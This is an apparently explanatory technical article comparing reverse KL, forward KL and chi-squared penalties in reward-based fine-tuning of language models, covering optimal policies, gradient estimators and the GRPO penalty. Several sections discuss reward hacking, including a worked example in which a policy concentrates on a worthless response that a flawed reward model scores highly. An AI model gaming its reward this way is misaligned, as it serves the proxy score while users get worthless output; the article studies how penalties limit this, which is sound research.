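# Forward KL and chi-squared penalties compared with reverse KL in reward-based fine-tuning of language models

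## The penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model close to its starting point

Reward-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to write by predicting large amounts of text, and usually to follow instructions by imitating examples. In this stage, it writes its own responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm and its vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards. The model being trained is called the policy, π. For a prompt x, it gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in y. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before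 this stage.

The reward has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second neural network, the reward model. Developers usually train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between responses, train the reward model on those preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as typical programs. For a mathematics problem, the checker may compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0.

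In both cases the standard objective has the same form:

maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the policy's own responses. D is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive when they differ. The penalty coefficient β sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward. At β = 0 only reward counts, and at a very large β the policy hardly changes. Developers can let β vary during training. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, in the first work to apply RLHF to language models. They chose a target distance from the reference model, and a controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the policy was too far away and lowered it when the policy was too close. Later recipes mostly went back to a small fixed β.

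### What the penalty guards against

The penalty is used mainly because rewards are imperfect. Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that the developers want, and the two diverge under strong optimisation. Reward hacking, which much of the literature calls over-optimisation, is a rise in proxy reward that comes with a fall in true reward. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas a reward-hacking model may earn high proxy reward on new prompts too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the aim as enough movement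 to improve behaviour without leaving the region where the proxy is reliable.

Without some restraint, optimisation can also degrade the text into repeated phrases, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. The model can lose skills too, because the reward usually covers only a small part of what the reference model could do. InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, had this problem on public language benchmarks, and its developers added ordinary pretraining text to the objective as a further remedy.

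Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. If one response scores highest, the policy with the highest average reward gives it all the probability, even if other responses score nearly as well. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of response when several good kinds exist.

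The penalty is a crude protection against all of these because it depends only on the policy and the reference model, so it contains no information about which responses are good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of checkers that make mistakes, states that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes, "not the direction of that change."

Many RLVR recipes have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models that reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such a model may move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero in the standard objective. Lambert names further examples among models that use tools: GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. This is partly because a program that checks answers is harder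 to fool than a learned reward model, though checkers do accept some wrong answers. The penalty remains standard in RLHF. A comparison of penalties in RLVR should therefore include a run with no penalty, since that is now a common default.

### The divergences

All the penalties are functions of the probability ratio u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). A response with u = 2 is twice as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the reference model. Because u is a product over tokens, it can be very large for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, u is about 21,000, while log u is only about 10. Much of the difference between the penalties is in how they treat such large values.

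Reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of log u over the policy's responses. It is large when the policy often writes responses that are improbable under the reference model. Most practical RLHF uses reverse KL as the regulariser (*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, 2026). Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is the average of −log u over the reference model's responses. It is large when the policy has almost stopped writing responses that the reference model often writes. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (u − 1)² over the reference model's responses. Because of the square, a few responses with very large ratios can dominate it.

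These are all f-divergences. Each has the form E_ref[f(u)], an average over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For reverse KL, f(u) = u log u, since weighting the reference model's responses by u gives the same average as sampling from the policy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded, compares each model with the average of the two. The functions in the table match those in *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), except for a factor of one half on chi-squared.

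The last two columns give values for a made-up prompt with only two possible responses. In the first case the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.999 and 0.001. In the second case the reference model gives 0.999 and 0.001, and the policy has moved to 0.5 each. Logarithms are natural.

| Penalty | f(u) | Policy nearly drops a common response | Policy promotes a rare response |
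|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| Forward KL | −log u | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared, halved | ½(u − 1)² | 0.50 | 124.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If the policy in the first case stopped giving the second response entirely, reverse KL would rise only to log 2, or about 0.69, and halved chi-squared only to 0.5, but forward KL would be infinite. The ordering changes in the second case. Making the rare response ten times rarer under the reference model would multiply the chi-squared penalty by about ten, add a little over 1 to reverse KL and leave forward KL almost unchanged. Of the three penalties, forward KL is therefore the strictest on dropping a response, and chi-squared is the strictest on promoting one that the reference model hardly ever gives.

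The choice of penalty hardly matters when fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. Near u = 1, u log u is approximately (u − 1) + ½(u − 1)², and −log u is approximately −(u − 1) + ½(u − 1)². The average of u − 1 over the reference model's responses is always zero, so both KL divergences are approximately half the chi-squared divergence, which is why the chi-squared penalty is defined with a factor of one half. Wang and colleagues leave this factor out, so a coefficient of β on their version is equivalent to 2β on the halved one. Coefficients from different papers can be compared only after checking which version each paper uses.

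Papers do not all use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" in the same way. Under the usual convention, as stated in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), the KL between a fixed distribution and one that is free to move is "forward" when the fixed one comes first. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call KL(π_ref‖π) "reverse-KL", although it is forward KL under this convention. Readers can tell which divergence a paper means from the formula or, if there is none, from a statement of which model supplies the samples.

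### The textbook rule about modes

Much of the interest in other penalties comes from a rule in statistics that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mode-covering (or mass-covering). A mode is a peak of a distribution, which for a language model means one kind of good answer among several. Wang and colleagues cite the mode-seeking property of reverse KL as a cause of the low variety in RLHF models' outputs and as a reason to try other divergences.

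The rule comes from a different task, approximating a fixed, complicated distribution P by a simpler one, Q. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) gives the reasoning. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), averages log(P/Q) over samples from P. The ratio becomes huge where Q is close to zero and P is not, so a good Q must put some probability everywhere that P does. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages log(Q/P) over samples from Q. Regions that Q leaves empty add nothing to this average, but putting probability where P is close to zero increases it greatly. Suppose P has two separate peaks and Q must be a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve that covers both peaks and the gap between them, while minimising reverse KL typically gives a narrow curve on one peak.

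The example depends on Q being unable to have two peaks. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) stresses this condition, because fully minimising either divergence recovers both peaks when the family of distributions is flexible enough to match P. A large language model is a very flexible family. A penalty also differs from a fit because it only keeps the policy near the reference model, while the reward pulls the policy elsewhere. The paper argues that the rule does not carry over to penalties for these reasons, and it is safest to treat the rule as a hypothesis about them.

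Testing the hypothesis requires measures of variety. One is entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), which is zero when the policy always gives the same response and grows as probability spreads over more responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the negative of reverse KL, the standard penalty, equals the policy's entropy plus the average of log π_ref over the policy's responses. Subtracting reverse KL from the reward therefore rewards both variety and text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

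For tasks with a checker, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. If a model always solves only the same half of the problems, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. A model with a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every problem has the same pass@1, but its pass@8 is 99.6%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) starts from the pattern that most concerns researchers here, in which RLVR raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at larger k. Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because a model could write the same correct solution to a problem every time and still score perfectly.

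### Three things that go by the name of forward KL

"Using forward KL" can mean any of three different things, and results for one do not automatically transfer to the others. Readers can tell them apart by checking which distribution the formula compares with π.

Forward KL can replace the standard reverse KL penalty when its target distribution is the frozen reference model. The objective is then E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π). *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) presents it alongside the reverse KL version as an alternative for RLHF. Unlike the reverse KL penalty, the forward KL penalty needs responses from the reference model, while the reward term still needs responses from the policy. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adopts forward KL partly because its training data already consist of reference-model responses.

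Other work measures the distance from the policy that generated the current batch of responses, often written π_old. Training usually proceeds in rounds, and an update that moves too far from π_old relies on data that no longer represent the model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls a penalty on KL(π_old‖π) "forward KL regularization". *CPGD* (2025) calls the same quantity "policy drift" and prefers this direction because it splits into one term per token and avoids reweighting the samples. Such a penalty limits each update, but π_old is replaced after every round, so the penalty does not limit how far the reward can move the policy from the original model over many rounds. A training run may penalize distance from both π_old and the original model, and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats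 these as two separate KL terms. The recent RLVR recipes that drop the reference penalty often keep some limit on distance from π_old.

Forward KL can also be the training loss itself, with no separate reward term. The developers choose a target distribution that already favours good responses and minimise KL(target‖π). Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the simplest case. Lambert shows that its loss equals the forward KL from the data distribution to the model, up to a constant. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret filtering methods such as STaR and RAFT in the same way. These methods sample many responses and train the model to imitate the ones with high reward, which approximates a forward KL loss towards a target concentrated on high-reward responses. Because the model is fitted to a target, as in the textbook example, the argument about covering modes applies more directly here, provided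 that the target has several modes, which it won't if the filter keeps only one kind of answer.

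## What each penalty asks the model to become

For a given reward, penalty and β, exactly one policy maximizes the objective. This optimal policy does not depend on the training algorithm, and it has a simple formula for the penalties compared here. A real training run may end far from it, either because the run is too short or because it never samples important responses. The formula still shows where further training would lead, and it separates the effects of the penalty from those of the algorithm.

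### Deriving the optimal policy

Fix one prompt and write R(y) for the reward of response y. The policy is then a list of probabilities, and the objective is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the probabilities must add up to 1 and none may be negative. Moving a small amount of probability onto y earns R(y) per unit. The penalty changes by β f′(u) per unit, where f′ is the derivative of f, because the factor π_ref(y) cancels when one differentiates. The net gain is R(y) − β f′(u).

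At the optimum, the net gain must be equal for all responses that have positive probability. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would improve the objective. The common value is λ, the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

f′(u) = (R(y) − λ)/β wherever π(y) > 0

The constant λ depends on the prompt but not on the response. Wang and colleagues derive this condition for general f-divergences. Their version has a second multiplier, which can be nonzero only when the policy gives the response zero probability.

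For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1. Solving for u gives an exponential, and everything in it except the reward is a constant that goes into the normaliser Z:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Each extra β of reward multiplies the ratio u by e, or about 2.7.

For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, which gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is the same multiplier λ, written with a capital letter because it must be larger than the maximum reward for all the probabilities to be positive. Λ has no closed formula in general, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that exactly one value makes the probabilities sum to 1, because their sum falls steadily from infinity to zero as Λ rises from the maximum reward towards infinity. A computer can find this value by repeatedly halving an interval.

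For half chi-squared, f′(u) = u − 1, which gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (R(y) − λ)/β)

If no response ends up at zero, λ is the average reward of the reference model's responses. The policy then raises the probability of responses that score above this average and lowers the probability of those below it, in proportion to the difference. A response whose reward is β or more below λ gets a probability of exactly zero. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), a study of ways to select among sampled responses, gives the same formula with a constant that is smaller by β. It also shows how to compute the constant quickly from a sample by sorting the responses by reward and removing the lowest-scoring ones until all that remain have positive probability.

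In all these formulas, the constant has to be inside the inverse of f′. Wang and colleagues also print a version that divides the result by a normaliser Z instead. That version is correct for reverse KL, because subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as dividing the exponential by a constant, but it fails for other penalties. With forward KL and positive rewards, it would give the largest boost to the lowest-scoring responses.

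### Very large and very small ratios

The condition on f′ also gives the reward difference needed for a given ratio. In the table, each difference is relative to a response whose probability stays the same (u = 1).

| Penalty | Ratio u in the optimal policy | Reward lead needed for u = 100 | Reward deficit that gives u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(R/β)/Z | 4.6β | 4.6β |
| Forward KL | β/(Λ − R) | 0.99β | 99β |
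| Half chi-squared | max(0, 1 + (R − λ)/β) | 99β | 0.99β |

Under forward KL, the reward lead that a rare response needs to become common stays below β, however much its probability increases. Under half chi-squared, the required lead grows linearly with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so a thousandfold increase needs a lead of 999β. Reverse KL is in between, with each tenfold increase adding about 2.3β.

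The order reverses for responses that the policy nearly drops. Under forward KL, the deficit needed grows without limit as u approaches zero. Under half chi-squared, a deficit of β is enough to remove a response. Reverse KL is again in between. Its penalty for dropping a response is finite, but the penalty's slope at u = 0 is infinite, so restoring a tiny amount of probability always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. The optimal policy under reverse KL therefore never reduces a response's probability to zero, although it can come extremely close.

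If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the formulas limit how far any ratio u can move. Under reverse KL, u stays between exp(−R_max/β) and exp(R_max/β). Under half chi-squared, u cannot exceed 1 + R_max/β, but it can be zero. Under forward KL, no response's probability falls by more than a factor of 1 + R_max/β, but the only limit on an increase is that a probability cannot exceed 1. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor 1 + R_max/β is 11, while the upper limit under reverse KL is about 22,000.

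*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses the ceiling under half chi-squared to sample from this optimal policy without training a model. Its algorithm draws responses from the reference model and accepts each one with a probability proportional to u. The number of draws needed grows with the largest possible ratio, so it is roughly proportional to R_max/β for half chi-squared but can grow like exp(R_max/β) for reverse KL.

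Letting probabilities reach zero causes a problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a family of methods that train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. These methods use the condition on f′ in reverse, writing the reward as β f′(u) plus a constant for the prompt that cancels when they compare two responses. This works only if every response has positive probability. Under pure chi-squared, all dropped responses have ratio u = 0 whatever their rewards, so the ratio no longer determines the reward.

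*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by adding reverse KL to half chi-squared. Under the mixed penalty, f′(u) is u + log u up to a constant. When u is large, the first term dominates and the policy behaves as it does under chi-squared. When u is small, the logarithm dominates and keeps every probability above zero. The ratio stays between about exp(−R_max/β) and about 1 + R_max/β. The results for the paper's method, χPO, therefore apply to the mixed penalty, and pure chi-squared may behave differently when u is small.

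Jensen-Shannon divergence resembles forward KL for large ratios. Its derivative at ratio u, log(2u/(1 + u)), never exceeds log 2, so a reward about 0.69β higher than that of a response whose probability is unchanged is enough to support any increase in probability. The divergence is also bounded, so a sufficiently large reward can always outweigh it.

### An example with a reward hack

Suppose the reference model has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives a poor answer with probability 0.599, a good answer with probability 0.400, and a reward hack with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10. The hack is worthless to users, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest score.

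At β = 1, reverse KL multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, e and e¹⁰, which gives 0.599, 1.087 and 22.03. After dividing by their sum, the hack has about 93% of the probability. For forward KL, the constant Λ is 10.0011, just above the hack's reward, and the hack gets about 90%. For half chi-squared, λ is the average reward under the reference model, 0.400 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.41. The ratios of new to reference probability are 0.59, 1.59 and 10.59, so the hack gets 1.06%.

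| Policy | Poor answer | Good answer | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 59.9% | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 2.5% | 4.6% | 92.9% |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 6.0% | 4.4% | 89.6% |
| Half chi-squared, β = 1 | 35.3% | 63.6% | 1.06% |
| Reverse KL, β = 4.04 | 53.3% | 45.6% | 1.06% |
| Forward KL, β = 10.46 | 57.0% | 41.9% | 1.06% |
| Half chi-squared, β = 0.3 | 0% | 96.8% | 3.2% |

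At β = 1, forward KL leaves the poor answer more probable than the good one, because Λ is just above 10 and both rewards are so far below it that the difference between them has little effect on their probabilities. The mixed penalty of Huang and colleagues, with a coefficient of 1 on both parts, gives probabilities of about 47%, 52% and 0.8%.

The two KL penalties look similar at β = 1 only if the hack is not too rare. If its reference probability were one in a trillion, reverse KL would give it a probability of about one in 77 million, because a factor of e¹⁰ is far too small to make up for its rarity. Forward KL would still give it about 90%, because at this β, keeping about a tenth of the probability on the two common answers is enough to keep the penalty small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the optimal policy under forward KL can put probability on the highest-reward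 response even if the reference model never gives it.

This matters for language models because any particular long response is extremely improbable. A training run with forward KL may not find such a hack, because a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model would have to sample the response before it could learn that the reward is high. The optimum implies only that forward KL would do little to stop the policy once it had found the hack.

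### Why coefficients are not comparable

Much of half chi-squared's large apparent advantage in controlling the hack at β = 1 comes from its being a stronger penalty at that coefficient. Lowering its coefficient to 0.01 gives the hack 90%, about as much as forward KL gives it at β = 1. Comparing the penalties at the same β could therefore show a large difference that changing a coefficient would remove.

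A fairer comparison adjusts the coefficients so that each policy gives some outcome the same probability. Reverse KL at β ≈ 4.04, forward KL at β ≈ 10.46 and half chi-squared at β = 1 all give the hack 1.06%. The good answer then gets about 46% under reverse KL, 42% under forward KL and 64% under half chi-squared, compared with 40% in the reference model. Limiting the hack to this level with forward KL prevents nearly all of the possible improvement. In this example, chi-squared still has an advantage after tuning.

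Matching the policies on average proxy reward instead gives a similar result. Half chi-squared at β = 1 has an average of 0.74. Reverse KL reaches the same average at β ≈ 2.88, where the hack gets 2.7%, and forward KL reaches it at β ≈ 9.55, where the hack gets 3.3%.

The example favours chi-squared because the rare response is a hack. If it were an unusually good answer that deserved its reward of 10, chi-squared would still keep its probability at 1.06%, and reverse KL at β = 1 would be a much better choice.

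The penalties' relative strength changes from prompt to prompt, so no fixed conversion between their coefficients would make them equally strong on every prompt. For example, if a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1 for every penalty, the optimal policy's success rate depends on how often the reference model already succeeds.

| Reference model's success rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Half chi-squared |
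|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 1.1% |

Half chi-squared is the weakest restraint on the easier prompt, where it removes wrong answers completely, and by far the strongest on the harder one. In general, it removes all wrong answers once β is no larger than the reference model's success rate. On harder prompts, it can multiply the success rate by at most 1 + 1/β, which is 11 here. A developer who wants the model to learn solutions it almost never finds would need a much smaller β, which would also weaken the restraint on rare reward hacks.

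Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten. A β taken from a paper that used a different reward model may therefore have quite a different effect, even with the same penalty. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt has no effect, because λ absorbs it.

Published comparisons are more informative if they vary β widely for each penalty and show the whole range of results. The choice of quantity on which to match the policies also matters. Many plots show reward against reverse KL from the reference model. Among all policies at a given reverse KL, the optimal policy under the reverse KL penalty has the highest average proxy reward, because that is what the objective maximises. If the plot shows proxy reward, the optimal policies under other penalties can therefore at best equal it. The reverse KL penalty has no such guaranteed advantage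 if the plot shows true reward.

### Equally rewarded responses keep their proportions

For a given prompt, all the formulas make u a function of the reward alone. Two responses with the same reward therefore have the same u. If both have positive probability, then

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)

Suppose the reference model's 10% success rate on the easier prompt above consists of a standard solution at 9% and an unusual one at 1%. With β = 0.1, these rise to about 90% and 10% under reverse KL or half chi-squared, and to about 82% and 9% under forward KL. The ratio stays at nine to one under all three penalties, whatever the value of β.

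GX-Chen and colleagues state this result for both directions of KL and use it to help explain mode collapse. The derivation extends it to any penalty of the form E_ref[f(u)] with f strictly convex, because f′ then takes each value only once. The one exception is a pair of responses that the policy gives zero probability, which leaves their ratio undefined. This can happen under pure chi-squared, but not to correct answers in RLVR, because they have the highest reward.

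If every correct answer earns the same reward, no penalty in this family has an optimal policy that spreads probability more evenly among the correct answers than the reference model does. The penalties can still differ in how much probability they leave on wrong answers, and they can differ when rewards are unequal. The second difference matters in RLHF because a reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. A small gap in reward has an exponential effect on probability under reverse KL but a linear effect under half chi-squared, as long as the policy gives both responses nonzero probability.

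These formulas are for penalties on whole responses, but many training programs compute a penalty separately at each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) compares the two approaches for reverse KL. The whole-response penalty adjusts each token according to the divergence at that token and all later ones, while the usual token-level penalty leaves out the later ones. The two push the policy in different directions, so a run with a token-level penalty may not approach the optimal policy given here.

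### What the theory guarantees

Sample-complexity theory studies how much feedback an algorithm needs to bring its score on the penalised objective within a small gap ε of the optimal policy's. For a fixed dataset of reference-model responses, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that about 1/ε examples are enough with half chi-squared, however poorly the data cover the responses the optimal policy prefers. With reverse KL, the number needed in the hardest cases also grows in proportion to the largest ratio u in the optimal policy. When training collects new preferences as it goes, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* proves that the gap can shrink in proportion to 1/T over T rounds under either KL or a mixed chi-squared penalty, but its conditions exclude pure chi-squared.

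Both papers measure how far a policy falls short of the optimum on the objective that includes the penalty. A policy can therefore come close to the optimum because a strong penalty keeps both near the reference model, which is the intuition Zhao and colleagues give for their chi-squared result. These guarantees do not show which penalty leads to the highest true reward; Huang and colleagues address that question with a separate bound. The guarantees also assume that the true reward belongs to a known, limited set of candidate functions. Neither paper tests its guarantees on a language model. The experiments use small simulated decision problems and, in one case, images of handwritten digits.

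## Computing the penalty during training

A training program cannot compute these divergences exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response. Instead, it uses a few sampled responses to estimate the gradient (written ∇), the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the objective fastest. The estimate can be noisy, which makes individual updates erratic and is the main difficulty with chi-squared. It can also be biased, which makes the average update follow a different objective from the intended one. The most common implementation of "reverse KL" has this bias and on average follows the gradient of forward KL.

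### One gradient formula for every penalty

For a single prompt, the average reward is Σ π(y) R(y). Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so its gradient is E_π[R · ∇log π]. To estimate this gradient, the program samples responses from the policy, finds the parameter change that would make each one more probable (∇log π), and weights that change by the response's reward.

The divergence is Σ π_ref f(π/π_ref). Differentiating f gives f′(u) · ∇π/π_ref, and the factor π_ref cancels:

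∇D_f = Σ f′(u) ∇π = E_π[f′(u) · ∇log π]

*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for the tokens of a generated image. The formula has the same form as the reward gradient, so a program can apply any of the penalties by replacing R with R − β f′(u). Here f′(u) is log u + 1 for reverse KL, −1/u for forward KL and u − 1 for half chi-squared.

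Adding a constant to f′(u) doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so E_π[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = 0. Reverse KL can therefore use log u and forward KL can use 1 − 1/u, which makes all three weights zero at u = 1. At u = 100, the weights are 4.6 for reverse KL, 0.99 for forward KL and 99 for chi-squared. These equal the reward leads, in units of β, that a response needs to reach u = 100 in the optimal policy.

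Constants in the penalty add noise when the sample is small. Chiang and colleagues keep them, and argue that forward KL restrains the model too weakly because −1/u is always negative and so always raises the adjusted reward. That argument applies to their implementation, which centres the rewards before subtracting the penalty. The average update depends only on differences in f′(u) between responses. Because −1/u rises with u, forward KL still favours responses whose probability has fallen.

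### Three estimators of reverse KL

Most training code uses one of three estimators from a blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman. For a response sampled from the policy, they are:

- k1 = log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = 1/u − 1 + log u

The average of k1 is reverse KL by definition, but k1 is negative for any response with u below 1, and its values can vary widely. The extra term in k3, 1/u − 1, averages zero over the policy's responses because Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so k3 has the same average as k1. It is also never negative. The average of k2 differs from reverse KL, though only slightly when the two models are close. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found k3 more accurate than k1 overall. k2 was also more accurate than k1 with few samples, but less accurate with many because of its bias.

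The advantage of k3 can disappear when the policy is much narrower than the reference model. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 points from a narrow bell curve and estimated its reverse KL from a curve five times as wide. The true value was 1.134. Over four repetitions, the k1 estimates ranged from 1.126 to 1.135, while the k3 estimates ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. k3 has infinite variance here because very rare points have enormous values of 1/u.

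### In the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract an estimator from the reward, treating it as a plain number, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and use automatic differentiation to compute how it changes with the parameters. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, with k1 in the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others, puts k3 in the loss. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it for its R1 reasoning model.

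The two placements give different gradients because changing the parameters has two effects on the average of an estimator k. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the policy gives each response. By the product rule,

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k · ∇log π]

Automatic differentiation does not follow the sampling step, so putting k in the loss gives only the first term. Only the second term results if k is in the reward instead. The table shows what remains when the samples come from the current policy.

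| Estimator and placement | Weight on ∇log π | Penalty applied on average |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log u | Reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | None |
| k2 in the loss | log u | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the reward | log u + 1/u − 1 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − 1/u | Forward KL |

An accurate estimate of the divergence can therefore give a useless gradient. With k1 in the loss, differentiating log π − log π_ref removes the reference model and leaves only noise. The k2 estimate of reverse KL is biased, but its gradient is exactly right. Liu and colleagues stress this point and recommend using either k2 in the loss or k1 in the reward.

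Putting k3 in the reward makes training lower reverse KL but raise forward KL. If a response has fallen to one hundredth of its reference probability, k3 gives it a penalty weight of about +94, which pushes its probability down even further. Reverse KL would give it a weight of −4.6, which would raise the probability again.

### Why the GRPO penalty is forward KL

The result for k3 in the loss matters most, because GRPO is so widely used and its developers describe the penalty as KL(π‖π_ref). The argument has four steps:

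1. Differentiate k3 for one response. The term 1/u = π_ref/π gives −(1/u)∇log π and the term log u gives ∇log π, so ∇k3 = (1 − 1/u)∇log π.
2. Average over responses from the policy. The part with weight 1 averages zero, which leaves −E_π[(1/u)∇log π].
3. Write the average as a sum. Since π · (1/u) = π_ref, it equals −Σ π_ref ∇log π, an average over the reference model's responses.
4. Compare it with forward KL, Σ π_ref log(π_ref/π). Only −Σ π_ref log π depends on the policy, and its gradient is the expression in step 3.

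Tang and Munos published this proof in 2025 and called the practice a bug. They point out that the penalty comes entirely from the term 1/u − 1, which is there to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant keeps the estimate of reverse KL correct on average but scales the penalty by the same constant, so a constant of zero removes the penalty. In their simulations, a policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the forward KL optimum rather than the reverse KL one. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident.

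In practice, GRPO computes k3 separately for each token, using that token's ratio. At each position, the average gradient is that of forward KL between the two models' next-token distributions. However, the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas forward KL over whole responses would take it from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the token-level loss does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, even in part. The loss encourages the policy to keep assigning probability to the reference model's possible next tokens, but only after text the policy still generates.

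The proof also requires samples from the current policy. After the first update on a batch, the samples come from an older policy, π_old, so each one needs an extra weight of π/π_old. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO applies this weight automatically. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually leave it out. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* works out the weights needed for both directions of KL and each estimator. A 2026 presentation of the same work describes GRPO's gradient as biased for its intended objective.

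Several fixes keep k3 as the logged value but change its gradient. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by the ratio of the policy to a frozen copy of itself. The ratio equals 1, so the value stays the same, but differentiating the ratio restores the missing term and gives the weight log u. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which gives the same gradient on fresh samples.

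### Reading comparisons that use GRPO as the baseline

If a paper compares forward KL with "reverse KL" and the reverse KL run is standard GRPO, both runs use a form of forward KL. Any difference between them must come from something else, such as the source of the samples, the strength of the penalty, or computing the penalty on tokens rather than whole responses. A loss of variety under standard GRPO suggests that a forward KL penalty on the policy's own samples fails to prevent the loss, but it is not evidence about reverse KL.

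According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, nearly every GRPO implementation has this problem. The guide advises putting the penalty in the reward and reporting both the estimator and its placement. When a paper gives only the name of the penalty, the published code or configuration files often show both.

The mislabelling matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model, because the two KL divergences are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH dataset of competition problems with β = 0.001. The k3 loss and a correct reverse KL gradient gave similar rewards at the same distance from the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which it differed from greatly at the start. The correct token-level gradient reduced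 reverse KL steadily, while the k3 loss made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens helped further. Success was measured by reverse KL, so this test shows that the gradients differ but not that reverse KL produces a better model.

GRPO also complicates comparisons of β because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation but does not divide the k3 loss. If one of eight responses is correct and the rewards are 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the reward differences. This has the same effect as dividing β by three for that prompt. Liu and colleagues recommend subtracting the penalty from the rewards before any rescaling, so that the balance set by β stays the same.

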